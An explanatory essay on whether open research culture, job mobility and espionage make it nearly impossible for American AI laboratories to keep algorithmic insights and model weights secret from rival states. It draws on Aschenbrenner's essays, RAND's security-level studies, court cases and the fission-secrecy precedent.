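# Open research culture and the difficulty of protecting AI secrets

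## The argument and the research culture it describes

Some writers on AI and national security argue that American AI companies will find it nearly impossible to keep their most valuable knowledge from rival states, especially China, because of how AI researchers work. Researchers publish their results, discuss their work with friends at competing companies and change employers often, so what one laboratory learns soon spreads. In a milder version of the argument, these habits make secrets easy to leak but could change.

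Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known statement of the argument in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the American non-profit research organisation RAND, is the most detailed study of the problem so far.

### Weights and insights

A spy in an AI company could try to steal two different things. One is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Producing the file takes a great deal of money, computing power and expertise, but whoever copies it can run the model without repeating that work. The thief can also retrain the model for new purposes and, as Aschenbrenner points out, get around its makers' safeguards.

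An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Aschenbrenner calls an insight an "algorithmic secret" when its owner keeps it private. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term broadly. It covers improvements to training, such as a new network design or a better way to clean data, and tricks that make a finished model run more cheaply or reason better. It also covers methods that developers apply after the main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. It excludes raw data and textbook knowledge.

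A state that steals an insight does not immediately get a working model, as it would by stealing weights, but it can use the insight in every model it trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a rival that learned the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors described it in public, and so could have made each of its later language models much more usable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain each year. Stealing insights is therefore attractive to a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips, since better algorithms partly make up for the missing hardware.

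A training recipe is of little use, however, to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. China has all of these in some quantity, so it has much to gain from insights. A terrorist group has none of them and would gain more from the weights of a finished model.

The two also differ in how a company can guard them. Weights are very large files that a company can confine to a few well-defended servers, while a training recipe may exist at once in code, an internal document, a slide and several people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal, and experts at their workshop said that some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

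### A field that publishes

Machine learning took its research norms from academia. A researcher with a new result typically posts a preprint, a paper put online before formal review, then presents the work at a conference and releases the code. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, measured part of this practice across 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Those conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Over the same decade, the share of experimental papers that offered their code rose from 13% to 69%. The researchers used a language model to count any paper that gave a link to code, working or not, so the 69% is a better measure of authors' intent to share code than of whether others could run it. Conference rules do not seem to explain the rise. Authors were already sharing more each year before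 the first of the five conferences introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and Coakley and colleagues found no general acceleration afterwards.

Companies joined in, and gave away some of the most valuable ideas the field has had. In June 2017 Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, described the transformer, the network design behind modern large language models. Nearly all of them worked at Google. Most earlier translation systems had processed a sentence one word at a time, each step waiting for the one before, which wasted hardware that can do many calculations at once. The transformer compares all the words with one another in parallel. Its central operation fits on a line:

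Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The network turns each word into three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value, and stacks them into the tables Q, K and V. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for how relevant each word is to every other word. Dividing by the square root of dₖ, the length of a key, stops the scores from growing so large that the network learns badly. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and the network blends all the values in those proportions to produce the output for each word. "Attention Is All You Need" also gave the number of layers, the formula for the learning rate and the hardware (eight graphics chips, for three and a half days for the larger model), so competitors could learn these design and training details without spying.

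In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) published something with an even more obvious commercial use. They worked at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and wanted to know how best to divide a fixed budget of computing power between a bigger model and more training text. Earlier advice was that a developer with ten times the budget should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters (the learned numbers), and fitted the results in three ways. Across the three fits, the best model size grew in proportion to the budget raised to a power between 0.46 and 0.50, and the best amount of text in proportion to the budget raised to a power between 0.50 and 0.54. Both should therefore grow roughly as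 the square root of the budget, so ten times the computing power calls for a model about three times larger and about three times as much text.

To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (fragments of words). This took the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests and cost much less to run because it was a quarter of the size. It took more than 400 training runs to reach the finding, but anyone can pass it on in a sentence: if the size of the model doubles, the amount of text should double too.

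### Talk and turnover

Much knowledge spreads informally, either before a paper appears or without one. Researchers at rival companies often trained together, meet at the same conferences and go to the same parties in San Francisco. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that poster sessions and dinners are natural places to draw information out of researchers, who may not know which technical details are protected and which they can publish. Participants in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentioned insiders leaking milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities among the pressures that spread AI advances. However, a leaked milestone reveals much less than a leaked method. Hearing that a competitor has got something to work gives a rival a reason to try it and may help it avoid dead ends, but the rival still has to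 do most of the work.

The same informality exists inside companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented laboratory that has no internal barriers. A researcher choosing training data asks a colleague on another team how a new training recipe behaves. The colleague pastes the whole recipe, including settings and analysis, into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher saves a copy on a laptop. Neither means any harm, but a hacker could now get the recipe by breaking into any one of those employees' accounts.

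Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, which does not enforce non-compete agreements, the contracts that forbid a departing employee to work for a competitor. A company there can still bind its staff to confidentiality and sue over stolen trade secrets, but it cannot stop a researcher from joining a competitor. Some researchers may not realise that part of what they know belongs to their old employer. All eight inventors of the transformer, for example, had left Google by 2023. Łukasz Kaiser had joined OpenAI, and the other seven had helped to found companies of their own.

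### Aschenbrenner's case

In mid-2024, Aschenbrenner considered how this research culture would look to a hostile intelligence service. His chapter on security, "Lock Down the Labs", is a polemic aimed mainly at the companies' carelessness. He wrote that thousands of people across the leading laboratories had access to the most important secrets. He said the companies did almost no background checks, did little to keep knowledge of one project from people working on another, and kept sensitive material on online services that are easy to hack. He added that staff gossiped at parties and that passers-by could look through the office windows.

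He also stressed that even a small leak could do serious damage. People at quantitative trading firms, which depend on secret methods for beating the market, had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage. He thought many key AI secrets were similar. Rivals could also obtain secrets by hiring, and a Chinese laboratory could at any time offer $100 million to someone who knows them all. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed practically everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model, offering a very senior grade and a direct line to its chief technology officer in America.

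The story is second-hand and describes recruitment, which is legal and which every technology company does. He does not report that anyone accepted an offer or disclosed a secret. But the story does show why the academic custom of listing authors is awkward for companies. Even if a company removes every useful technical detail from a paper, competitors can use the author list to find people worth hiring.

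The chapter's most original argument is that the insights used to build AI systems need strong protection years before the systems' weights do. Aschenbrenner thought that a copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when he wrote his essays, would do little for China without the recipe behind it. The weights he thought it important to protect were those of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, once somebody had built it. Even that would take years of preparation, because it called for new hardware and differently designed data centres. But the insights that go into AGI come earlier than the system itself. He believed that the laboratories were already working out, in 2024, how to get past the "data wall", the point at which developers run short of internet text to train on. A rival that learned the answer could use it in every later training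 run. He estimated that such insights would be worth as much to China as having at least ten times its computing power, and expected key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months.

Aschenbrenner reinforced the point by quoting the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who likened security at the American laboratories to Swiss cheese. Andreessen assumed that all of them were "fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads" of their research and code. This claim is much stronger than Aschenbrenner's, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Andreessen called it an assumption and offered nothing to support it. As Hetzner reported in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (2024), Andreessen was also attacking Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who had defended the company's decision to publish less. Andreessen declared that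 the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately, then explained that he did not want it to. His purpose was largely to make closed development look foolish.

### What "nearly impossible" would require

Stripped of its rhetoric, the argument has four premises.

1. Some of the most valuable insights are compact enough to remember and to pass on in a short conversation.
2. The research culture spreads those insights to many people.
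3. Rival states are trying to collect them.
4. The controls that would stop this, such as vetting staff, limiting who knows what and restricting travel and talk, clash with the way researchers work.

Therefore, rival states will get the insights.

The argument applies to insights and not to weights because it depends on secrets being compact enough to share in conversation, and nobody can recite billions of numbers. When Aschenbrenner worries about weights, he worries about state hackers and poor computer security, which would be a problem even in a company whose researchers talked to no one. Some insights aren't compact either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe training systems that run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which no one could pass on in conversation. The conclusion "nearly impossible" therefore follows only if the part that fits in a conversation is usually the part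 that matters. The transformer and the Chinchilla result show that it sometimes is.

The third premise is the least controversial, and Aschenbrenner expected it to become more true over time. He thought China had not yet grasped what was at stake and so had not begun its most extreme efforts.

Most of the disagreement is over the fourth. "Clash" might mean that proper controls would wreck the research, or only that researchers would hate them and the work would slow down. The evidence from RAND fits the second meaning better. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed that the strictest controls would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration, but disagreed over whether the protection was worth it. Aschenbrenner attributed much of the resistance to competition. A company whose security measures slow it by 10% loses ground to companies that don't take them.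 A rule that bound every company equally would remove this obstacle without changing any researcher's habits.

The four premises support a weak or a strong conclusion, depending on how they are read. If wide sharing is only how laboratories currently work, and controls are only expensive, then secrets are hard to keep under present habits. The strong conclusion, that secrets are nearly impossible to keep, requires that AI research cannot do without wide sharing and could not continue under controls tight enough to work.

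Aschenbrenner accepts only the weak reading. He calls the secrets "defensible", since perhaps only a few dozen people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the problem is "not intractable", although they doubt that a company could ever isolate its insights completely. Aschenbrenner blames the leaks mainly on loose talk, open access and weak vetting, rather than on publication. By his account, these problems persisted after the leading laboratories stopped publishing their advances, which they had done by 2024. The transformer and Chinchilla papers show what a major insight looks like and how freely researchers once shared such insights, but they are not examples of the leaks he complains about.

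The strong reading comes from Andreessen's business partner. The published summary of Horowitz (2026), in *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future*, includes the claim that "keeping secrets was always a delusion" at Google and OpenAI because they employ so many Chinese nationals. That reason concerns who works there and has little to do with openness, and the summary gives no evidence that any of these employees passed anything on. The method of theft Andreessen had in mind, bribing cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, also has little to do with openness, since it would work just as well at a company whose researchers had never published a paper.

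## How AI secrets leak, and how much openness has to do with it

Research culture is to blame for leaks only if secrets get out mainly through routes it creates. RAND's study of algorithmic insights lists the possible routes, and a handful of court cases and security reports show which ones people have tried.

### The routes RAND identified

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built their study around a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts contributed, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. The experts judged whether each method of theft was feasible for each of five classes of attacker. The researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5 and compared them with the experts' views of how well defences would work.

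The five classes come from RAND's earlier work on model weights, which calls them levels of operational capacity (OC).

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skills, working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
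| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, working for several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, human spying and physical operations, working for a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

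RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal groups because defending against either costs about the same. Insiders have far less money, but they already have access. The leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a company with valuable secrets could well face one.

A high score means that many experts thought a route feasible, but it doesn't show how often thieves use it. The researchers did not count leaks, and they warn that their list of routes is incomplete. The panel also leaned towards security. RAND lists four participants under security engineering, four under security leadership and three under human spying, but only one under AI research, so few of them were well placed to judge how much AI researchers tell one another.

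The study lists 44 routes in nine categories, ranging from running malicious code to breaking into buildings. Of these, 38 come from RAND's work on weights and six are specific to insights. Only two of the six depend directly on how researchers talk and move between jobs. One is elicitation, in which a spy draws out information in a seemingly ordinary conversation. The other is the knowledge former employees carry away. Three more are ways of watching or listening, from outside a building, through devices hidden inside it or over somebody's shoulder. The last is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

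The experts ranked human sources as their top concern. They worried especially about employees letting things slip in casual conversation, in conference talks or at social events, which technical controls alone cannot prevent. This supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about gossip at parties. But the same category includes bribery, extortion, seduction and planting a trained agent as a job applicant, which work against any organisation. RAND's examples of recruited spies include Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency and Robert Hanssen at the FBI, two agencies that had some of the strictest secrecy rules in America.

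Several routes scored as feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including finding passwords that staff have left exposed, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking employees, learning from former employees and tampering with software the company uses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the success of these attacks mainly to the defender's mistakes. Most of these mistakes are as likely at a bank or a hospital as at an AI laboratory, and a company can correct them without asking its researchers to stop discussing their work with friends.

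### Where weights are safer, and where they are not

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, describes five levels of defence. The second includes a rule that weights be kept on servers and never on laptops or other local devices, which eliminates whole groups of attacks on employees' machines. No rule does the same for insights, because people need to see them to do their work.

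The difference in size also changes what an attack is worth. A photograph of a whiteboard might capture an entire insight, but it cannot capture a model's weights and at best might help with a later attack. An insight's exposure depends on how complicated it is, how many people need it, where they keep it and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Its value to a thief depends on how many kinds of model it improves and how long its advantage lasts before others discover it independently, which can be anywhere from a few weeks to years.

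AI tools used inside a company are a newer way for secrets to leak. A coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may reveal one team's secret method to an employee on another team who doesn't have permission to see it, even if the two teams never discuss it.

Research habits can still put weights at risk in three ways, one of which is staff access. Nevo and colleagues considered five settings in which companies must protect weights: training, research, internal use, public access through the company's servers, and installation on a customer's own premises. Weights are hard to protect during research because people who study and modify a model need to work closely with it. If a laboratory grants this access freely, spies have more people to hack, bribe or impersonate.

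Extra copies are another risk. A research team may make a local copy for convenience, or keep a backup, and guard it less carefully than the original. This is also common outside AI. RAND cites breaches through poorly protected copies at Uber, Heathrow Airport and the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

Finally, AI developers depend on open-source software, which anyone can inspect and outsiders often help to write. An attacker who slips malicious code into a widely used component may reach every company that installs it. The workshop's experts rated attacks through the software supply chain as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. Openness creates this risk, but secrecy about research would not remove it, because a company that stopped publishing papers would still rely on the same software.

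### Theft by an insider

The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place at Google. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says Ding stole thousands of pages of confidential information about AI technology for China's benefit.

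In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned part of that verdict, acquitting Ding of economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria also wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The convictions for stealing trade secrets stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

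The case proves that one employee can take a great deal, but it does not prove that the Chinese state asked for or received the material. Ding took documents, not just what he remembered, and the secrets concerned Google's AI supercomputing rather than model weights.

A norm against publishing would have made no difference, since Google was already keeping the documents confidential. Stricter limits on which engineers could open which files might have reduced what he could take, and closer monitoring might have caught him sooner. The only openness that could have played a part was inside the company, and even that is uncertain, because engineers need some confidential documents to do their jobs.

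### Job moves and tacit know-how

Employees who change companies also take knowledge with them, even if they steal nothing. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

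On 15 June, Lin dismissed the revised complaint too and barred xAI from amending it again. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former senior xAI engineer, to reveal confidential information about the Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. She reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, a point that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) treats as central to the ruling.

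The judge's rulings settle whether xAI had a case against OpenAI, but not how much the eight employees knew or how much of it they used in their new jobs. Trade-secret law works best against somebody who copies a file. It is much less useful when employees take only their experience to a new job.

Much of that experience is tacit know-how, which people learn by doing a job and seldom write down. An engineer who has worked on several large training runs may recognise the early signs that one is about to fail, or know which tempting shortcut wasted a month last year. Participants in RAND's study considered knowing what does not work an important part of an insight. Papers usually leave most of this out because they describe the method that succeeded.

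The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's spending gives some idea of what lies behind a published recipe. In the technical report on its V3 model, DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that analysts have estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That hardware had other uses, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the cost of DeepSeek's know-how. But employees who leave DeepSeek know more than the technical report's readers, who learn only what worked in the end. They also remember the experiments that failed, and can help when the recipe goes wrong on another company's machines.

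Employees changing jobs are probably a more important source of leaks than published papers. A company can decide what goes into a paper, but it cannot erase what a departing employee knows.

Tacit know-how also complicates the argument that secrets are nearly impossible to keep, because that argument relies on insights that fit into a short conversation. A stranger at a party might hear the idea behind a new training method, but would struggle to pick up the skill needed to make it work, which takes years to build. A rival state that wants the skill has to hire someone who has it or cultivate a source, which takes longer and gives counter-intelligence officers more chances to notice.

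More secretive norms would reduce leaks through departing researchers but not end them, because people would still leave. If each researcher knew only one part of a project, each would take less with them. When researchers move between American companies, China gains nothing directly, but more companies hold the secret, and a spy can target whichever has the weakest security.

### Impersonation and hacking

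Hackers can exploit professional friendliness without meeting anybody. In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint described a campaign by a group it calls TA419 and links to China, which impersonated real people to get the email logins of AI policy experts. According to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026), the hackers posed in February as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. From July they used the names of two former US officials to invite experts to join an AI policy panel that did not exist or to help with a Senate report on export controls.

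Proofpoint concluded that the hackers wanted to learn how America makes AI policy, rather than to steal technology. They targeted fewer than ten people, mostly at think tanks, universities and law firms. An earlier campaign came closer to the laboratories. In May 2024, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), Proofpoint found that a Chinese-speaking group had sent emails on AI themes to fewer than ten people, all with ties to one leading American AI organisation, to try to install malware on their devices. The emails alone don't show that anything was stolen.

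A warier culture would help here, because researchers who are used to helpful exchanges with strangers are easier to deceive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that remote work removes simple checks, such as asking a colleague across the room whether an email is genuine. But the hackers' method also works outside AI, on anyone whose job involves answering reasonable requests from people they haven't met. Policy experts could hardly do their work if they refused all such requests.

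### Copying through the product

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, requires no contact with the laboratory's staff. A competitor opens accounts with an AI service, sends it large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The accounts may be ordinary paid ones or fraudulent ones that hide the competitor's identity. In 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models. That September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a warning about distillation.

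The copier gains training material this way that can pass on some of the model's abilities, but not the original weights or a description of how the developer trained the model. In a related technique, model extraction, an attacker tries to work out the model's internals from its answers. Researchers have used the kind of access any customer can buy to recover one component of OpenAI models, the table of numbers that represents fragments of text. The experts behind RAND's 2024 report disagreed widely about how far such attacks could go.

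Secretive research norms would not have prevented distillation. A laboratory whose staff never published, gossiped or changed jobs would be just as exposed if it sold the same access to the same customers. Companies can defend against distillation when they sell access, by checking who opens accounts, looking for suspicious patterns of use and limiting what the service reveals. Withholding the model from the public would also work, but the company would lose the revenue from selling access. Distillation is therefore evidence against the idea that American AI companies can keep everything valuable to themselves, but it does not show that open research is the reason they can't.

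### What officials suspect

In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). They may have good reasons for concern that they cannot discuss in public. But testimony about a general threat is different evidence from a trial like Ding's, where prosecutors had to prove particular acts and the judge threw out the charges they could not support. The warning was also a criticism of the agencies, and it would be just as serious if AI researchers kept secrets well.

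The small number of public cases does not show how much spying takes place. A successful spy leaves nothing for a court to examine, a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to tell its customers, and an intelligence agency may keep quiet so that it can watch the thief. There would therefore be few public cases even if Andreessen were right that China was downloading the laboratories' code every night.

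The record is also skewed towards leaks that leave evidence. Copying files or opening thousands of accounts can leave traces, but a useful remark over dinner usually doesn't, and the person who made it may never realise that it mattered. Court cases and security reports are therefore least likely to reveal loose talk, the channel most closely tied to research culture.

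## The case that a research community can keep secrets

Companies cannot detect most careless talk about secrets, but they can limit how many employees know important ones. This is why Aschenbrenner is optimistic that secrets can be kept. In *Situational Awareness*, he accepts that many people at a laboratory may need to know the basic idea behind a breakthrough, but he thinks a company could restrict the details to the few dozen who need them, and vet and closely monitor those people.

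Limiting how many people know a secret can make a leak much less likely, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 2,000 people know it, the chance that nobody leaks it that year is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. If 30 people know it, the chance is about 97%. Real spies would concentrate on the 30, so a company would have to protect each of them better than it protected each of the 2,000.

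The proposal works best when an insight's value lies in its details, as with a long training recipe whose settings took months to find. It helps less with something like the Chinchilla result, where the basic idea is nearly the whole insight. A frontier model also combines many breakthroughs. A lab might trust only a few dozen people with each one, but the engineers who run the final training would know parts of many.

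### Trading firms

Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms as evidence that private companies can keep such secrets. He says these firms keep their edge even though an hour's conversation could reveal enough to destroy it. If he is right, a secret can be quick to explain and still be kept, which weakens the argument that compact insights are bound to leak.

AI laboratories differ from trading firms in several ways, but pay is probably the least important, since both industries make their best researchers rich. But trading firms often hold back part of a bonus for years, and people who leave for a competitor may lose it.

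Contracts matter more. Trading firms in New York and London commonly pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, sometimes more than a year, and by then much of what they know is out of date. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so most of the leading AI companies cannot use this method.

Jane Street, the trading firm Aschenbrenner names, has a few thousand employees, so size alone doesn't explain much of the difference between trading firms and AI labs. But one small desk can run a trading strategy from start to finish, while a large AI model may need hundreds of people. Trading firms also never had a publishing tradition to give up. A trader's reputation depends on profits the employer can measure privately, whereas AI researchers have built their reputations on papers anyone can read.

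Even trading firms have leaks. In April 2024 Jane Street sued the rival firm Millennium Management and two traders who had moved there, accusing them of taking a valuable options strategy. During the case a lawyer let slip that the strategy involved India. The parties settled that December, so no court decided whether the traders had taken anything.

Aschenbrenner thinks that copying the habits of secretive hedge funds would protect AI laboratories much better against ordinary economic espionage, but he doesn't think it would stop China's intelligence services if they made AI their first priority. A security expert told him that even after a crash programme by the companies, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI. Getting the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project.

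### Physicists and nuclear fission

The physicists in Aschenbrenner's historical precedent had habits much closer to those of AI researchers. In early 1939 they were publishing quickly on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that the results would help Germany build a bomb and urged his colleagues to keep them secret. Most refused. Niels Bohr, the most respected of them, insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. In April, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published evidence that each fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a new explosive.

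The next dispute was over graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many, so that they can split more uranium. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, who worked with Szilard at Columbia University, measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found it promising. When Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, Fermi thought the request absurd and lost his temper, but he eventually agreed.

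In early 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg, got it wrong and concluded that graphite would not work. Aschenbrenner, who takes the story from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, says the Germans had no published figure to check Bothe's against. They chose heavy water instead, a scarce form of water made with a heavier kind of hydrogen, and Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed their project.

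Some historians think the secret mattered less. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the trouble to impurities in the graphite. By Walker's account, army officials understood that purer graphite might work but thought it too expensive to make, and they expected to get heavy water from Norway. In 1942 the army decided that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. If Walker is right, Fermi's silence deprived the Germans of a useful check, but their project would probably have failed anyway for lack of money and industrial support.

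In early 1939 physicists treated secrecy as a betrayal of science, but by the middle of 1940 they were practising it. The speed of that change is the more useful part of the story for AI. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which American journals sent papers on fission. The committee held back the sensitive ones, and their authors could publish after the war with the original submission date, so they did not lose credit for being first. The system was voluntary, and it began more than a year before the United States entered the war.

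The same history shows the limits of not publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Klaus Fuchs and other spies later took bomb designs out of Los Alamos, a guarded military laboratory. The precedent is good evidence that researchers can learn to stop publishing, but much weaker evidence that they can keep secrets from a determined intelligence service.

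### RAND's five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what protecting an insight would involve. Their five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to RAND's five classes of attacker, so ISL3 should stop most criminal groups and insiders, and ISL4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading states. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it, along with the matching protection for model weights.

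| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that watches important computers for intruders | Slight |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Slight |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code words; screening of new employees; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Review of publications and social media posts; strict rules on foreign travel; a duty to report relationships | Changes how the organisation operates |
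| ISL5 | Government-style clearance for staff; no remote work on insights; living quarters on site | Changes it still further |

The main change from level to level is stricter compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. At ISL2 this is an informal habit. The helpful colleague in RAND's invented laboratory, who pasted a training recipe into a busy chat channel, would instead send it only to the team that needed it. At ISL3 the company lists its compartments, records who belongs to each and uses its login system to enforce membership.

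At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption, and the operating system stops even a privileged user in one compartment from opening files in another. A spy hired by the company would then reach only one area of research. At ISL5 nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this rule especially hard on AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

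Other ISL4 measures help expose spies already inside. Employees must take holidays and rotate duties, since irregularities tend to surface when the usual person is away. The company can also set canary traps, giving different people slightly different false details. If one version turns up outside, the company knows whose copy leaked.

RAND's researchers consider ISL1 and ISL2 cheap and think many AI companies have probably adopted them already. ISL3 is more burdensome, but defence contractors and other regulated businesses already work under similar measures. ISL4 and ISL5 would require companies to operate differently and might be unachievable without government help. They also take years to prepare for, because secure buildings and vetting systems are slow to set up.

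These judgements come from experts rather than trials, and the experts disagreed about some measures. Several from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential. Even a company that meets ISL5 could plausibly claim only to stop most of the top-priority operations of the strongest states.

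A separate group, the non-profit SL5 Task Force, is working with security staff from frontier developers to turn the highest level, security level 5, into something companies can build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft published for the group. The group wants companies to be capable of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

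The draft calls for an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the most important weights sit in enclaves with a physical limit on how much data can leave, so a thief who defeated every other defence still could not get the file out quickly. That limit does little to protect insights, since a few lines of code would fit through almost any connection. Staff vetting is more relevant to insights. It has five tiers, with basic checks at the lowest and interviews with employees and their referees at the highest two. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough, or whether companies would need the government's help.

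### What the companies have done

The leading AI companies have already become much more secretive about their research. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which developed Chinchilla, had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Coakley and colleagues found that papers at the main AI conferences became more open over roughly the same period. The wider field carried on while a few companies stopped sharing their valuable secrets, which suggests that frontier research can continue without full publication.

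Anthropic has cut passages from the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, partly to protect intellectual property, but every full-time employee can read the complete text.

AI companies later added security measures inside their offices. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which is based on Financial Times reporting, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its own employees, and has warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there.

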